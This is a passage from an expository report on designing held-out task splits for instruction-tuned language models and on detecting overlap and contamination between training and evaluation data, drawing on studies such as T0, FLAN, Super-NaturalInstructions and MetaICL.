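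With a guide like this, an agent that knows the game well and ignores the advice will beat one that follows it. The score then partly measures whether the agent can spot bad advice, which is a useful ability but probably not the one the researchers meant to test.

SkillsBench tested guides that models write for themselves. In three of the combinations, the agent wrote its own skills and then tried the task with only those. It did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills. Li and colleagues found that the agent sometimes never opened what it had written, that writing the skills took effort away from the task, and that some of the skills were confidently wrong. Wrong content therefore explains only part of the loss, and the experiment doesn't measure how much.

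A correct guide can also lower an agent's score. Agents did worse with the expert-chosen skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some skills prescribed more procedure than the task needed, replaced a better approach that the agent would otherwise have used, or recommended software that it could not debug. Length also mattered, with compact skills raising the pass rate by 19.0 points and the most comprehensive ones by 0.7.

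Reading a guide is not a reliable way to judge it. *Skill Issue* (2026) tried several automatic ways of rating skills for a software project. In one run, the score went up even though the skill file was empty, because the judge model was rating the agent's writing. Other methods gave high scores to files that looked thorough but did not help the agent. Running the same tasks with and without the guide avoids this problem.

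### Guides that give away the answer

SkillsBench requires each skill to cover a class of problems and never give the solution to one of them. If the shop's guide contained "refund £23.50 to the card ending 4417", the agent would only have to copy it. An automatic check rejects skills that contain task-specific file names, unexplained numbers, expected outputs or commands copied from the reference solution. The task's instruction never names the skill to use.

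Some cases are still unclear. With skills, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5% on a task about detecting network intrusions, and from 1.9% to 94.4% on another task. Li and colleagues found that, in the ten tasks with the largest gains, the skills often supplied details that the checking program required, such as the exact format of a file. An agent without the skill may have understood the problem but failed because it didn't know the format. Such details belong in the task description, which the agent gets with or without the skills.

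### Guides in the training data

A model can also see a guide during training. MineDojo distributes its guides with the benchmark, so a developer who trains on everything in the download also trains on advice for the held-out tasks. The results "without a guide" then come from a model that has already been trained on the guides.

The YouTube tasks carry the same risk, though it is harder to see. Fan and colleagues trained their reward model, which judges whether an agent is making progress, on 640,000 short video clips and their narration, taken from the same YouTube database as the 1,042 tasks. An agent trained on that database may have seen a tutorial for a task that it later has to do unaided. This is fairly easy to prevent, because each task's metadata identifies the video and the part of it to leave out.

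SkillsBench lets contributors take skills from public repositories, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that some of these skills were in a model's pre-training data. If a model has memorised a skill, it will tend to do better when tested without being given that skill, so the measured gain from providing the skill will be too small.

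## How does the metadata decide which tasks are held out?

A designer who wants to know whether a model can do a new kind of task could simply draw some test tasks at random. But other tasks of the same kind would then stay in training, so a good score would not answer the question. Designers therefore use the metadata to keep whole groups of related tasks out of training. The full procedure has five steps:

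1. Choose the kind of generalisation to test, such as to new text, a new subject or a new kind of task.
2. Pick the metadata field that matches it: source for new text, domain for a new subject, type for a new kind of task.
3. Hold out every task in one or more groups defined by that field.
4. Remove any training task that shares a source with a held-out task. Otherwise the model may train on the same texts that it meets in the test.
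5. Set aside some of the remaining tasks as development tasks, for choosing settings.

### A pool of 12 tasks

In this invented pool, the online shop's emails supply two of the tasks:

| No. | Task | Type | Source | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spot complaints | classifying | shop emails | shopping |
| 2 | sum up an email in one line | summarising | shop emails | shopping |
| 3 | tell good reviews from bad ones | classifying | product reviews | shopping |
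| 4 | answer a question about a product | answering | product reviews | shopping |
| 5 | summarise a patient's letter | summarising | patient letters | medicine |
| 6 | correct the grammar of a letter | rewriting | patient letters | medicine |
| 7 | answer a question about a drug | answering | drug leaflets | medicine |
| 8 | put a warning into plain English | rewriting | drug leaflets | medicine |
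| 9 | sort articles by topic | classifying | newspaper articles | news |
| 10 | answer a question about an article | answering | newspaper articles | news |
| 11 | summarise an interview | summarising | radio transcripts | news |
| 12 | turn speech into tidy prose | rewriting | radio transcripts | news |

The number of training tasks depends on how the designer splits the pool:

| Split | Held out | Removed for a shared source | Left for training |
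|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3, 5, 10 | (step skipped) | 9 |
| By source: shop emails | 1, 2 | none | 10 |
| By domain: medicine | 5, 6, 7, 8 | none | 8 |
| By type: summarising | 2, 5, 11 | 1, 6, 12 | 6 |

A good score on the random split means the model can do other tasks like the ones it trained on. Each of the three held-out tasks has two training tasks of the same type and one from the same source, so we can't tell from the score whether the shared type or the shared source helped. Repeating the draw is unlikely to fix this, because only 4 of the 220 possible draws of three tasks hold out every task of one type.

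With the source split, a good score means the model can apply familiar skills to unfamiliar text. Its training included classifying reviews and summarising letters, but none of the shop's emails. The domain split is similar, except that the whole subject of medicine is new.

Only the type split tests whether a model can summarise without having trained on summarising. It is also the only one of the three metadata splits in which step 4 removes any tasks. Step 4 removes task 1, for example, because the model would otherwise train on the same emails that it has to summarise in task 2. It removes three of the nine remaining training tasks in total. Two of those three are rewriting tasks, so the model gets very little practice at rewriting, which the designer never meant to hold out.

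Setting aside development tasks shrinks the training set further. Suppose the designer wants them to be as unfamiliar as the final test. Task 8 is the only rewriting task left, so it can serve as a development task of an unseen type. Task 7 uses the same drug leaflets as task 8, so it must be removed from training too. That leaves tasks 3, 4, 9 and 10 for training, a third of the original pool.

### One task, one dataset or one category

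Mishra and colleagues tried four ways of splitting the 61 tasks of Natural Instructions, training BART separately for each. For the random split, they drew two tasks from each of the six categories, which left 49 for training. The other splits held out:

- one category, writing questions, so that the test tasks would be less similar to the training tasks
- one dataset, the science questions of QASC, so that nothing could leak between tasks from the same source
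- one task, writing questions for QASC

The scores are in ROUGE-L. Mishra and colleagues also tested GPT-3, which they did not fine-tune:

| Held out | BART, no instructions | BART, full instructions | GPT-3, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 random tasks | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| One category | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| One dataset | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| One task | 20 | 56 | 33 |

Each row covers different tasks, so a low score could just mean that the tasks were harder. GPT-3's scores are a rough check on this. GPT-3 scored higher on question writing than on the random tasks, so BART's score of 17 probably doesn't mean that question writing is unusually hard.

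In the random split, 11 of the 13 question-writing tasks stayed in training, and BART scored 46 on the other two. With the whole question-writing category held out, it scored 17. GPT-3 scored 33 in both cases. Training on similar tasks therefore seems to have made a very large difference. It mattered much less for writing answers, where BART scored 25 in the random split and 19 with the category held out.

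The random split also held out the entire verification category, because it drew two tasks from every category and verification has only two. BART scored 7 on verification, with or without instructions. Mishra and colleagues suggest that these tasks are inherently harder, partly because they are so unlike the rest of the pool. But BART also had no verification tasks to train on, which an average over the 12 randomly chosen tasks doesn't show.

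### Holding out similar categories

For T0, Webson and colleagues held out four categories:

- *inference*, which is another name for entailment
- *coreference*: working out whom or what a word such as "she" refers to
- *word-sense disambiguation*: deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences
- *sentence completion*: choosing the most plausible ending

They held out natural language inference because most people find it intuitive without having trained to do it, and they held out coreference resolution and word sense disambiguation for the same reason. They also held out sentence completion because it may be too similar to inference. Choosing a plausible ending is a lot like judging what follows from a sentence, and Webson and colleagues found no clear boundary between the two.

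To make the comparison with GPT-3 fair, they also did not train T0 on the datasets that GPT-3's developers had used to test GPT-3. That left 39 of the 62 datasets for training. They trained a second model, T0+, on those 39 and ten of the excluded datasets.

One of the ten was HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset with four options per question. Without training on it, T0 scored 33.65%, not far above guessing. T0+, which had trained on it, scored 85.79%. Some of this gap was due to the prompt, because T0's score rose to 57.93% when the researchers left out the instruction, but a gap of about 28 points remained.

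For FLAN, Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, which this report calls categories, and held out one cluster at a time. They therefore had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested, each taking about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. This method lets each model train on most of the pool, but it makes "FLAN" a family of models, no single one of which achieved all the published scores. By contrast, T0 is a single model that was tested on all four held-out tasks.

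The two teams disagreed about paraphrase tasks, in which a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Wei and colleagues considered these too similar to inference tasks, so they excluded both kinds from training when they tested either one. They also excluded both reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning tasks when they tested a cluster that combined the two.

Webson and colleagues kept paraphrase tasks in training. They argue that inference only requires one sentence to follow from another, whereas two sentences are paraphrases only if each follows from the other. "Rex is a poodle" implies "Rex is a dog", but the reverse doesn't hold. One of the researchers read through two inference datasets and found that almost none of the entailment examples were paraphrases. The team also cites an experiment in which a model did worse at inference if it had trained on paraphrases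 first.

This is reasonable evidence, but the experiment involved only one pair of datasets. T0's training set contained three paraphrase datasets out of 39, so removing them as a precaution would have been a fairly small loss. Because they stayed in, T0's inference scores come from a slightly easier test than FLAN's.

### Splitting by size, format and subject

Designers can also split a pool by how much data each task has. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, used 142 datasets to make seven splits, with 52 different held-out tasks between them:

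| Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| 61 with 10,000 or more training examples | 26 with fewer |
| 43 classification | 20 classification |
| 37 non-classification | the same 20 |
| 37 question answering | 22 question answering |
| 33 non-question-answering | the same 22 |
| 55 non-inference | 8 inference |
| 59 non-paraphrase | 4 paraphrase |

The size split was chosen because it matches how people would use such a model. A shop might have thousands of labelled complaints but only a handful of good summaries, and would want training on the complaints to help with the summaries.

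The classification and question-answering splits come in pairs, in which the held-out tasks stay the same and only the training tasks change. This avoids the problem with the Natural Instructions comparison, where each split tested different tasks. Min and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 770-million-parameter model, and first tested it without demonstrations. The scores are averages, on a scale from 0 to 100:

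| Held-out tasks | No fine-tuning | Trained on the same format | Trained on other formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 40.2 | 45.7 | 36.0 |
| Classification | 34.2 | 37.3 | 36.8 |

For question answering, training on other formats was worse than no training at all, but for classification, the format of the training tasks hardly mattered. A researcher who tried only one of these splits could have drawn the wrong general conclusion about how well training carries over to a new format.

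MetaICL, the method the paper is named after, trains a model to pick up a task from demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations in the prompt, it scored 46.0 on question answering after training on the same format and 38.5 after training on other formats. Its score dropped less than that of ordinary training when the format changed, but it was still below the 40.1 that the original model scored with 16 demonstrations and no fine-tuning.

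Min and colleagues also report separate results for held-out tasks from domains that don't appear in training, such as finance, poetry and climate. Excluding both a task type and a domain quickly reduces the number of tasks left for training. In the invented pool, testing task 5 with no summarising or medical tasks in training leaves six training tasks for a single test task.

A stricter split can give a higher score. After question-answering training, the model without demonstrations averaged 71.2 on the held-out tasks from unseen domains and 45.7 on all 22 held-out tasks. An unfamiliar subject is unlikely to have raised the score. More likely, the smaller set happened to contain tasks that suited the model, so the difference between the two averages doesn't measure the effect of domain.

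### What the source rule costs

Wang and colleagues chose 12 of the 76 categories in Super-NaturalInstructions by hand to hold out for testing. These include entailment, grammar correction and title writing, and contain 154 tasks, 119 in English and 35 in other languages. Wang and colleagues wanted the test to cover words, sentences and whole documents, and both classification and open-ended writing. They split the tasks only by category, although the metadata on language and domain would allow other splits.

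They then removed every training task made from the same dataset as a test task. For example, two test tasks come from QASC, one about finding overlapping text and one about tagging keywords. Any other task made from QASC, such as answering its questions, therefore can't be used for training, even though question answering is not one of the 12 held-out categories.

This left 757 training tasks for the English test. Wang and colleagues do not state how many tasks the rule removed, but their other figures give an estimate. Of the 1,616 tasks in the pool, 576 are not in English and 119 are English test tasks:

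1,616 − 576 − 119 − 757 = 164

The rule therefore removed about 164 of the 921 English tasks that were otherwise available, or 18%. For the test in other languages, which allows training tasks in any language, the same calculation gives 1,616 − 154 − 1,271 = 191 tasks, or 13%.

Removing 164 of the 921 training tasks probably had little effect on scores. Wang and colleagues found that scores rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubles. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 with 128 training tasks and 54.3 with 757, or about 2.3 points per doubling. Going from 757 tasks to 921 is a little over a quarter of a doubling, so the removed tasks would have added about 0.7 points if they were no more useful than average. Wang and colleagues removed them because they shared text with the test, so any much larger gain would probably have come from that overlap.

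The same rule can remove much of a small pool. In the invented pool, it removed a third of the remaining tasks. Natural Instructions has 61 tasks from only nine datasets, so a strict source rule could remove a large part of its training set.

The rule also depends on accurate records. The published list of test tasks includes one from "scitail" and another from "scitailv1.1", which are two versions of the same dataset. This caused no problem because both are test tasks. But if one had been a training task, a program that compared only the names would have missed the overlap. Checks on the text can catch such cases.

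### Tasks for choosing settings

Development tasks let researchers choose how long to train a model, how fast to change its parameters and which prompt to use without tuning on the final test.

Super-NaturalInstructions comes with separate lists of training, test and excluded tasks. According to its documentation, *Evaluation Setup of Natural Instruction V2*, users may set aside some training tasks for validation, but should use the test tasks only to report results. Users who pick validation tasks at random will usually leave other tasks from the same categories in training, so the validation tasks will be more familiar to the model than the test tasks. The settings that work best on the validation tasks may then not be the best for an unseen category.

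Meta Omnium, a benchmark of image tasks, has a fixed set of development data. Bohdal, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Meta Omnium*, built it from three main kinds of task:

- *classification*, or naming what an image shows
- *segmentation*, or marking which part of an image an object covers
- *keypoint location*, or finding points such as an animal's joints

For keypoint tasks, a model trains on photographs of cats and dogs. Researchers choose its settings using photographs of horses and sheep and a separate dataset of computer-generated animals, then test it on photographs of cows and a dataset of people. Development and test data therefore both include new animals from the dataset used for training, as well as an entirely new dataset. For classification, Bohdal and colleagues used only three of the ten datasets for training, reserving three for development and four for testing.

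They also held out a fourth kind of task, regression, in which the model estimates a number such as the angle from which a camera views an object. No unseen kind of task, including regression, has development data, so researchers choose settings that work well on new classes and new datasets, then test them on the new kind of task. This avoids tuning the settings on regression, but a low score could partly reflect settings that suit the other three kinds.

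FLAN's evaluation was less strict in this respect. Wei and colleagues wrote up to ten prompts for each dataset and reported two scores: the average across all prompts, and the score with the prompt that did best on a development set from the same held-out dataset. Their headline result, that FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, uses the best prompt. The model had not trained on the task, but the researchers had used labelled examples of it to choose the prompt. GPT-3 may have had the same advantage, since Webson and colleagues suspect that its published scores also come from prompts tuned by hand. The average is the more realistic figure for somebody with a new task and no labelled examples.

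### When the categories are unclear

All of these splits rely on someone putting each task in the right group. In the invented pool, "put a warning into plain English" counts as rewriting, but a designer could reasonably call it summarising. Task 8 would then move to the test set, and task 7 would have to leave training because it uses the same leaflets. The type split would then have four training tasks instead of six.

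Webson and colleagues had this difficulty with question answering, which covers a large share of their datasets. Some earlier researchers had sorted question-answering datasets by format, such as multiple choice or copying the answer from a passage, while Brown and colleagues had sorted them by content, such as general knowledge or commonsense.

Webson and colleagues think that sorting tasks by content makes more sense in principle. Most people would call a history exam and a physics exam different tasks, and care less about whether either was multiple choice. The researchers sorted by format anyway, because they could not find a workable way to decide which tasks test common sense. ARC, a set of grade-school science questions (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), supposedly tests common sense, but the researchers found most of its questions difficult themselves.

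Commonsense is also needed for many tasks that go by other names. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big," working out that "it" means the trophy is a coreference task, but it requires knowing how objects fit into containers. Webson and colleagues observe that newer inference and coreference datasets all require such knowledge in practice. If commonsense is a property of many tasks rather than a task of its own, removing the datasets labeled "commonsense" leaves plenty of it in training, and testing on them is much weaker evidence that a model can handle unseen tasks.

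The choice of labels can change which tasks count as held out. The FLAN paper puts four datasets (COPA, HellaSwag, PIQA and StoryCloze) in a single commonsense cluster, so a model tested on one of them could not train on the others. The T0 paper classes PIQA as multiple-choice question answering and the other three as sentence completion. Under the T0 scheme, COPA still counts as a held-out task for a model trained on PIQA, as T0+ was.

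Sorting by format did not remove the ambiguity either. Webson and colleagues explain that ARC belongs under multiple-choice questions because it offers answer options, but in their paper's list of datasets they put it under closed-book questions, which a model answers from memory.

A dataset can also contain several kinds of task at once. ReCoRD is labeled as question answering, but all of its questions amount to coreference, which means working out whom or what a passage refers to. T0 did not train on ReCoRD because Webson and colleagues had excluded its whole collection. They acknowledge that other question-answering datasets may contain inference or coreference questions, and that inspecting every dataset to remove them would be impractical. T0 may therefore have trained on some examples of the tasks that they tested as "unseen".

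## How is overlap between training and held-out tasks found?

Designers cannot find every overlap between training and held-out tasks from task labels, so they also compare the texts. They usually start by looking for shared runs of words. In newer checks, they then use a language model to read the pairs of texts that look most alike.

### One passage, two tasks

Suppose the shop trains its model to write questions about product reviews and holds out the task of answering them. The two tasks have different names and types, but they may use the same data:

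| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Training: write a question | a review of a kettle, and the answer "two years" | How long is the guarantee? |
| Held-out: answer a question | the same review, and "How long is the guarantee?" | two years |

The model saw this question next to its answer during training, so it may recall "two years" without using the review. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted similar leaks in tables of numbers, where an agent could look up values it was supposed to predict.

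A training task and a held-out task can come from prompts for the same dataset. For question answering datasets, FLAN and PromptSource, the prompt collection used for T0, include some prompts that ask the model to write a question instead of answering one. Iyer and colleagues left these prompts out of OPT-IML Bench because a dataset with both kinds of prompt does not fit into one category.

### Merging eight collections

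The problem grows when designers merge collections that draw on the same public datasets. SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia passages, appears in almost all eight collections behind OPT-IML Bench. If a designer held out only one copy, several others would remain in the training data under different names and with different prompts.

The eight collections list 2,207 tasks in total. From three of them, including CrossFit, Iyer and colleagues kept only tasks that did not appear in the other collections. Of the 1,991 tasks in the merged pool, they assigned 1,545 to training, 35 to development and 87 to testing. The remaining 324 are in none of these groups, presumably in part because of overlap.

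To find overlap, they compared every training task with every evaluation task:

1. Fill in the prompts, so that each example is a complete text.
2. Count the evaluation examples that share at least 13 consecutive tokens with a training example. Researchers call a run of n tokens an n-gram, so this is a 13-gram check.
3. Divide by the number of evaluation examples.
4. If the result is above 1%, have a person read the pair and decide whether training on one task would give an unfair advantage on the other. If so, remove one of them.

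For example, if 5 of 200 evaluation examples share such a run, the overlap is 2.5%, and a person reads the pair. An overlap of 2 in 200, or exactly 1%, is not enough for the pair to be read.

About 14,000 pairs were above the threshold. The final split has 1,545 × (35 + 87) = 188,490 possible pairs, so people read roughly 7% of them. Reading 14,000 pairs at one minute each would take more than 230 hours.

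The readers kept pairs that shared a broad resource such as Wikipedia but had unrelated answers. A model trained to sort Wikipedia articles by topic may have read the passage behind a held-out question, but that training did not include the answer, and the model had probably already read the article in pre-training. A rule that removes every pair with a shared source needs no readers, but it would remove these pairs too.

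*SCALECUA* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tasks for agents that operate a computer. It counts a training task derived from a benchmark task as a leak only if the training task also copies the goal or the program that checks the result. The comparison covered two benchmarks, OSWorld and ScienceBoard. By that standard, 0.19% of the training tasks were near-duplicates of OSWorld tasks, and 0.36% were near-duplicates of ScienceBoard tasks.

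The 1% threshold applies to each pair of tasks separately, so it can miss overlap that is spread across many training tasks. If 20 training tasks each overlapped with a different 1% of an evaluation task's examples, 20% of those examples would have leaked, but no one would have read any of the pairs.

Leaked examples can also raise scores on the rest of a task. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rewritten versions of 125 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy on 125 other mysteries rose from 66.0% to between 86% and 88%. But they had rewritten half the benchmark, so it's unclear how much a 1% overlap would matter. On a set of logic puzzles, training on rewritten copies barely helped and sometimes lowered the score.

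### Copies with few words in common

The 13-gram rule is still in use. *Tmax* (2026) applied it to tasks for agents that work at a command line and found no overlap between its own training tasks and two benchmarks. But two texts can pose the same problem without sharing 13 consecutive words:

| What changed | Example | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | a maths problem about selling duck eggs, before and after a paraphrase | 4 words |
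| Names and numbers | two problems about the ages of three people | 8 words |
| Prompt | one cause-and-effect question, as it appears in Super-NaturalInstructions and in FLAN | 6 words |
| One verb | "make a nether portal" and "build a nether portal" | 3 words |
| Language | an English question and its Chinese translation | usually none |

The age problems come from GSM-8K, a set of school maths questions. In one, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the other, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages. Both are solved the same way, by finding how many years away the birthday is, working out the other two ages on that day, and subtracting those years from each. The answers are 50 and 47.

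In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, the source of the duck-egg pair, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested a 10-gram check on reworded and translated exam questions, and the check found none of them. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on reworded GSM-8K test questions scored 95.3%, up from 28.7%. The researchers leave open whether a problem in which only the numbers have changed should count as contamination.

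Searching for shorter runs catches more copies. *Tulu 3* (2024) uses 8-grams but flags a test question only if matching runs cover more than half of its tokens. This method caught maths problems in which only the numbers had changed. It would still miss the age problems, because the eight words they share make up only a fifth of Emil's problem.

Shorter runs also cause more false alarms. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a 10-gram check matches two different questions about group theory because both offer the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True". Even a 13-gram check can raise false alarms if the prompts for two tasks begin with the same long instruction, because every example of one task will then match every example of the other.

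### Asking a model to compare

Yang and colleagues therefore split the search into two steps. A program first turns every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks out the training texts closest to each test question. A strong language model then checks whether each of these texts and the test question are reworded versions of each other.

Embeddings alone are not precise enough, because the right cut-off depends on the subject. A similarity cut-off of 0.8 works for abstract algebra questions but misses reworded sociology questions, while a cut-off of 0.4 flags many unrelated algebra questions as copies. With GPT-4 as the judge, the two-step method had F1 scores between 0.94 and 1 on the exam questions. F1 is 1 only if a method finds every copy and raises no false alarms.

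The judge is less accurate on harder cases. Spiesberger and colleagues tested their judge on 190 human-labelled pairs of programming problems. When one problem was part of the other, it missed 30.4% of the pairs from one competition site. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not copies. It was still far more sensitive than word matching. A 13-gram check would have removed only 6.09% of the copies the judge had confirmed for the competition problems, and 0.10% of those for a set of simple Python exercises.

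A model can also check whether training examples belong to held-out categories. For *MUFFIN* (2023), ChatGPT sorted each instance from several training sets into one of the 12 held-out categories of Super-NaturalInstructions or "none of the above". This kind of check could find coreference questions inside a question-answering dataset, a search that Webson and colleagues thought impractical to do by hand.

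*Gym-Anything* (2026) uses a judge's similarity ratings to split its tasks into training and test sets. Its pool has more than 10,000 tasks in over 200 pieces of software. The judge rates each pair of tasks within the same software on an eight-point scale, from "not similar" to cases where one task contains the other. A program then links the very similar pairs and puts each linked group entirely in one set. If task A is linked to B and B is linked to C, all three go in the same set, even if A and C have little in common.

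Comparing tasks only within the same software leaves far fewer pairs to judge. For example, 10,000 tasks spread evenly across 200 programs would give 245,000 pairs, compared with about 50 million for the whole pool. But the judge never compares similar tasks in different programs, such as "add up this column" in two spreadsheet programs.

### A check of 1,535 tasks

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) combined several of these methods to compare 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents with 3,251 evaluation instances. The instances came from 12 groups of benchmarks, covering coding, customer service, mathematics and ciphers.

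They first looked for identical texts and shared runs of 13 or 14 tokens, and found none. They then ranked the pairs in three other ways:

- by shared words and word pairs, with more weight on rare ones
- by shared runs of eight tokens, including mathematical symbols, which turned up in 405 pairs
- by Jaccard similarity, J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of five-token runs in the two texts

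Zou and colleagues gave the top pairs from each ranking to a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with the full descriptions of both tasks. They instructed it to label a pair contaminated if one task was a copy or light paraphrase of the other, or if only the names had changed and the structure and solution were the same. Shared tools or subject matter did not count. The model labeled none of the 190 pairs contaminated or uncertain, so they kept all 1,535 tasks.

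This is good evidence against copying and light paraphrase. It is weaker evidence against thorough rewording, because all three rankings depend on shared words or symbols, and the model checked only the top-ranked pairs out of about 5 million. For GSM-8K, it checked 15 pairs out of about 2 million. If a training task posed a GSM-8K problem in entirely different words, the pair might have ranked too low to be checked.

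Jaccard similarity is always low when one text is much longer than the other, so the highest value found, 0.006, does not by itself rule out overlap. If a question with 50 five-token runs appeared word for word inside an instruction with 1,000, the similarity would be only 50 / 1,000 = 0.05.

*LegoEnv* (2026) compares the similarity between training and benchmark tasks with the similarity among the benchmark's own tasks. In AutomationBench, a set of workplace tasks, 92.0% of the tasks were closer to another benchmark task than to anything in the training set. Only 0.4% of the training requests were closer to a benchmark task than benchmark tasks typically are to one another, compared with the roughly half expected if the requests had come from the benchmark itself.

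### Removing too much

The test is meant to show whether training on some tasks helps with others, and it can only help if the tasks have something in common. Removing every training task that resembles a held-out one would avoid most of these difficulties, but it would also undermine the test. If the shop held out summarising and removed every task that involved reading an email or writing a sentence, we would expect a low score.

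*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), a study of how to mix training tasks, distinguishes related skills from reused questions. It keeps two reasoning datasets, AQuA and StrategyQA, in its training pool even though BIG-Bench Hard tests similar reasoning. It reports that none of the pool's 6,072,160 examples exactly duplicates a test question, though exact matches are the easiest kind of overlap to rule out. The developers of a later version of FLAN were stricter and removed 44 tasks related to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to keep it held out.

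The experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues support keeping related material. The researchers also trained the model on the non-copied texts most similar to the MuSR mysteries. Its accuracy was 66.0% before training, 68.6% after training on one set of these texts, and 65.3% after training on another. Similar texts did not inflate the score on two other benchmarks either, and they considerably lowered it on the logic puzzles.

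Filters that are too broad can also remove useful training data. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) avoids matching on single words because long writing prompts share many stock academic phrases. Its filter requires a longer match and a shared specific detail, such as a title or a named person. It removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts.

The Tulu 3 team dropped any training set that overlapped with more than 2% of a final test. If a set overlapped with a development test, they dropped it only when the model did about as well without it, and otherwise removed just the matching examples. This removed 11.3% of the data in one maths set. Several rounds of cleaning slightly lowered the model's average score. The model may have lost useful training examples, an unfair advantage on the tests, or both.

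## What if the model met the held-out task in pre-training?

Checks on a benchmark's own training tasks leave out the pre-training data, which is most of the text a model is trained on. Zou and colleagues, for example, checked their own training tasks against the benchmarks, but their starting model's pre-training data may have included some of the same benchmarks. If it did, a good score would be weaker evidence that the model can do something new.

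### Three kinds of exposure

Suppose a benchmark holds out the task of answering trivia questions. Pre-training could have prepared a model for it in three ways:

- **The test instances themselves.** A web page contains a question from the test together with its answer, and the model recalls the answer.
- **Other instances of the same task.** A quiz page lists different trivia questions with their answers. For Webson and colleagues, such pages amount to training data for trivia.
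- **Text that teaches the format.** From practice questions for a driving test, a model can learn to choose one of four lettered options. That will help with trivia too if the test is multiple-choice.

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, call the first kind test data contamination and the second kind task contamination. Because of task contamination, a model that has read thousands of quiz questions is not really doing trivia "zero-shot", even if every test question is new to it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, apply the term "training on the test task" to any use of knowledge about the test during training, which covers the second and third kinds.

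Keeping the test questions private prevents only the first kind of exposure, and searching the training text for them detects only that kind.

### Searching the pre-training text

Webson and colleagues could run such a search for T0 because its pre-training text, a collection of web pages called C4, is public. They cut each test input into blocks of 16 tokens and looked up every block in an index of C4. Any shared run of 32 tokens contains a complete block, so the search should catch all overlaps of that length. They then read the examples that matched.

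| Held-out data | Examples with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, first sentences | 337 of 1,000 | 33.7% |
| RTE, first sentences | 329 of 3,000 | 11.0% |
| HellaSwag | 912 of 10,000 | 9.1% |
| RTE, second sentences | 156 of 3,000 | 5.2% |
| WSC | 4 of 146 | 2.7% |
| WiC | 20 of 1,400 | 1.4% |
| ANLI, second sentences | 6 of 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Winogrande | 0 of 1,767 | 0% |

The entailment datasets ANLI and RTE often take their first sentences from the web, so we should expect many matches. A model that has read one of these first sentences still has to judge a new second sentence. The RTE second sentences found in C4 were mostly short facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", which could help the model if knowing the fact gives away the answer.

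HellaSwag is more of a concern, because the correct ending comes from the same web page as the beginning. But T0 did little better than guessing on it with the usual prompts, so the overlap can't have helped much. Webson and colleagues considered the remaining datasets clean, though their search would not have found a textbook page of *other* entailment exercises.

GPT-3 had a worse problem with LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage from a book. GPT-3's training data included the collection of books the passages came from, and its developers estimated that 57% of the test examples were in the training data. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 72.5%, while T0, which is about the same size, scored 40.5% on the same version of the test. Webson and colleagues suspect that the overlap explains part of the gap, and left LAMBADA out of their evaluation.

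In 2026, Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They used embeddings and a language-model judge to look for rewritten versions of test problems as well as exact copies. The search covered 1% of the pre-training text and all the data from later training stages.

In the 1% of the pre-training text that was searched, every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had at least one rewritten version. For competition problems from CodeForces, checking only the closest match for each problem found rewritten versions of 28.4% of them, while checking the 100 closest found rewritten versions of 75.9%. A search of the other 99% of the text would probably find more.

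They also found exact copies of 70% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers had tried to filter out test data, and they reported results on ZebraLogic.

### Datasets from before and after

Outsiders who can't search the pre-training text can still compare dates. A model can't have pre-trained on a dataset that appeared after its developers collected their data. Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, five from the GPT-3 series and seven with downloadable weights, on 16 classification datasets. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs and newer in the other 56.

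For each pair, Li and Flanigan tested whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. Models did so significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without demonstrations in the prompt. From the pairs with newer datasets, Li and Flanigan then excluded those where they could get the model to produce examples of the task. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only 1 of the remaining 51 pairs.

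The newer datasets could simply have been harder. Li and Flanigan guarded against this by leaving out tasks known to be difficult for these models. They also found no relationship between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on it (R² = 0.001).

The 1-in-51 figure supports only limited conclusions. Many of those pairs involve open models that stayed close to the baseline even on the older datasets, so their failures on newer ones are weak evidence about exposure. The models also date from 2020 to 2023, and the result does not carry over to much more capable ones.

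A late release date doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen a dataset either. FOMC, a dataset about US monetary policy, came out in 2023, after the training data for every GPT-3 model in the study had been collected, yet the later models did well on it. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those inputs to update its models. The online shop would run the same risk if it tried its secret test emails on a model hosted by another company.

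Li and Flanigan also looked for direct evidence, using three methods:

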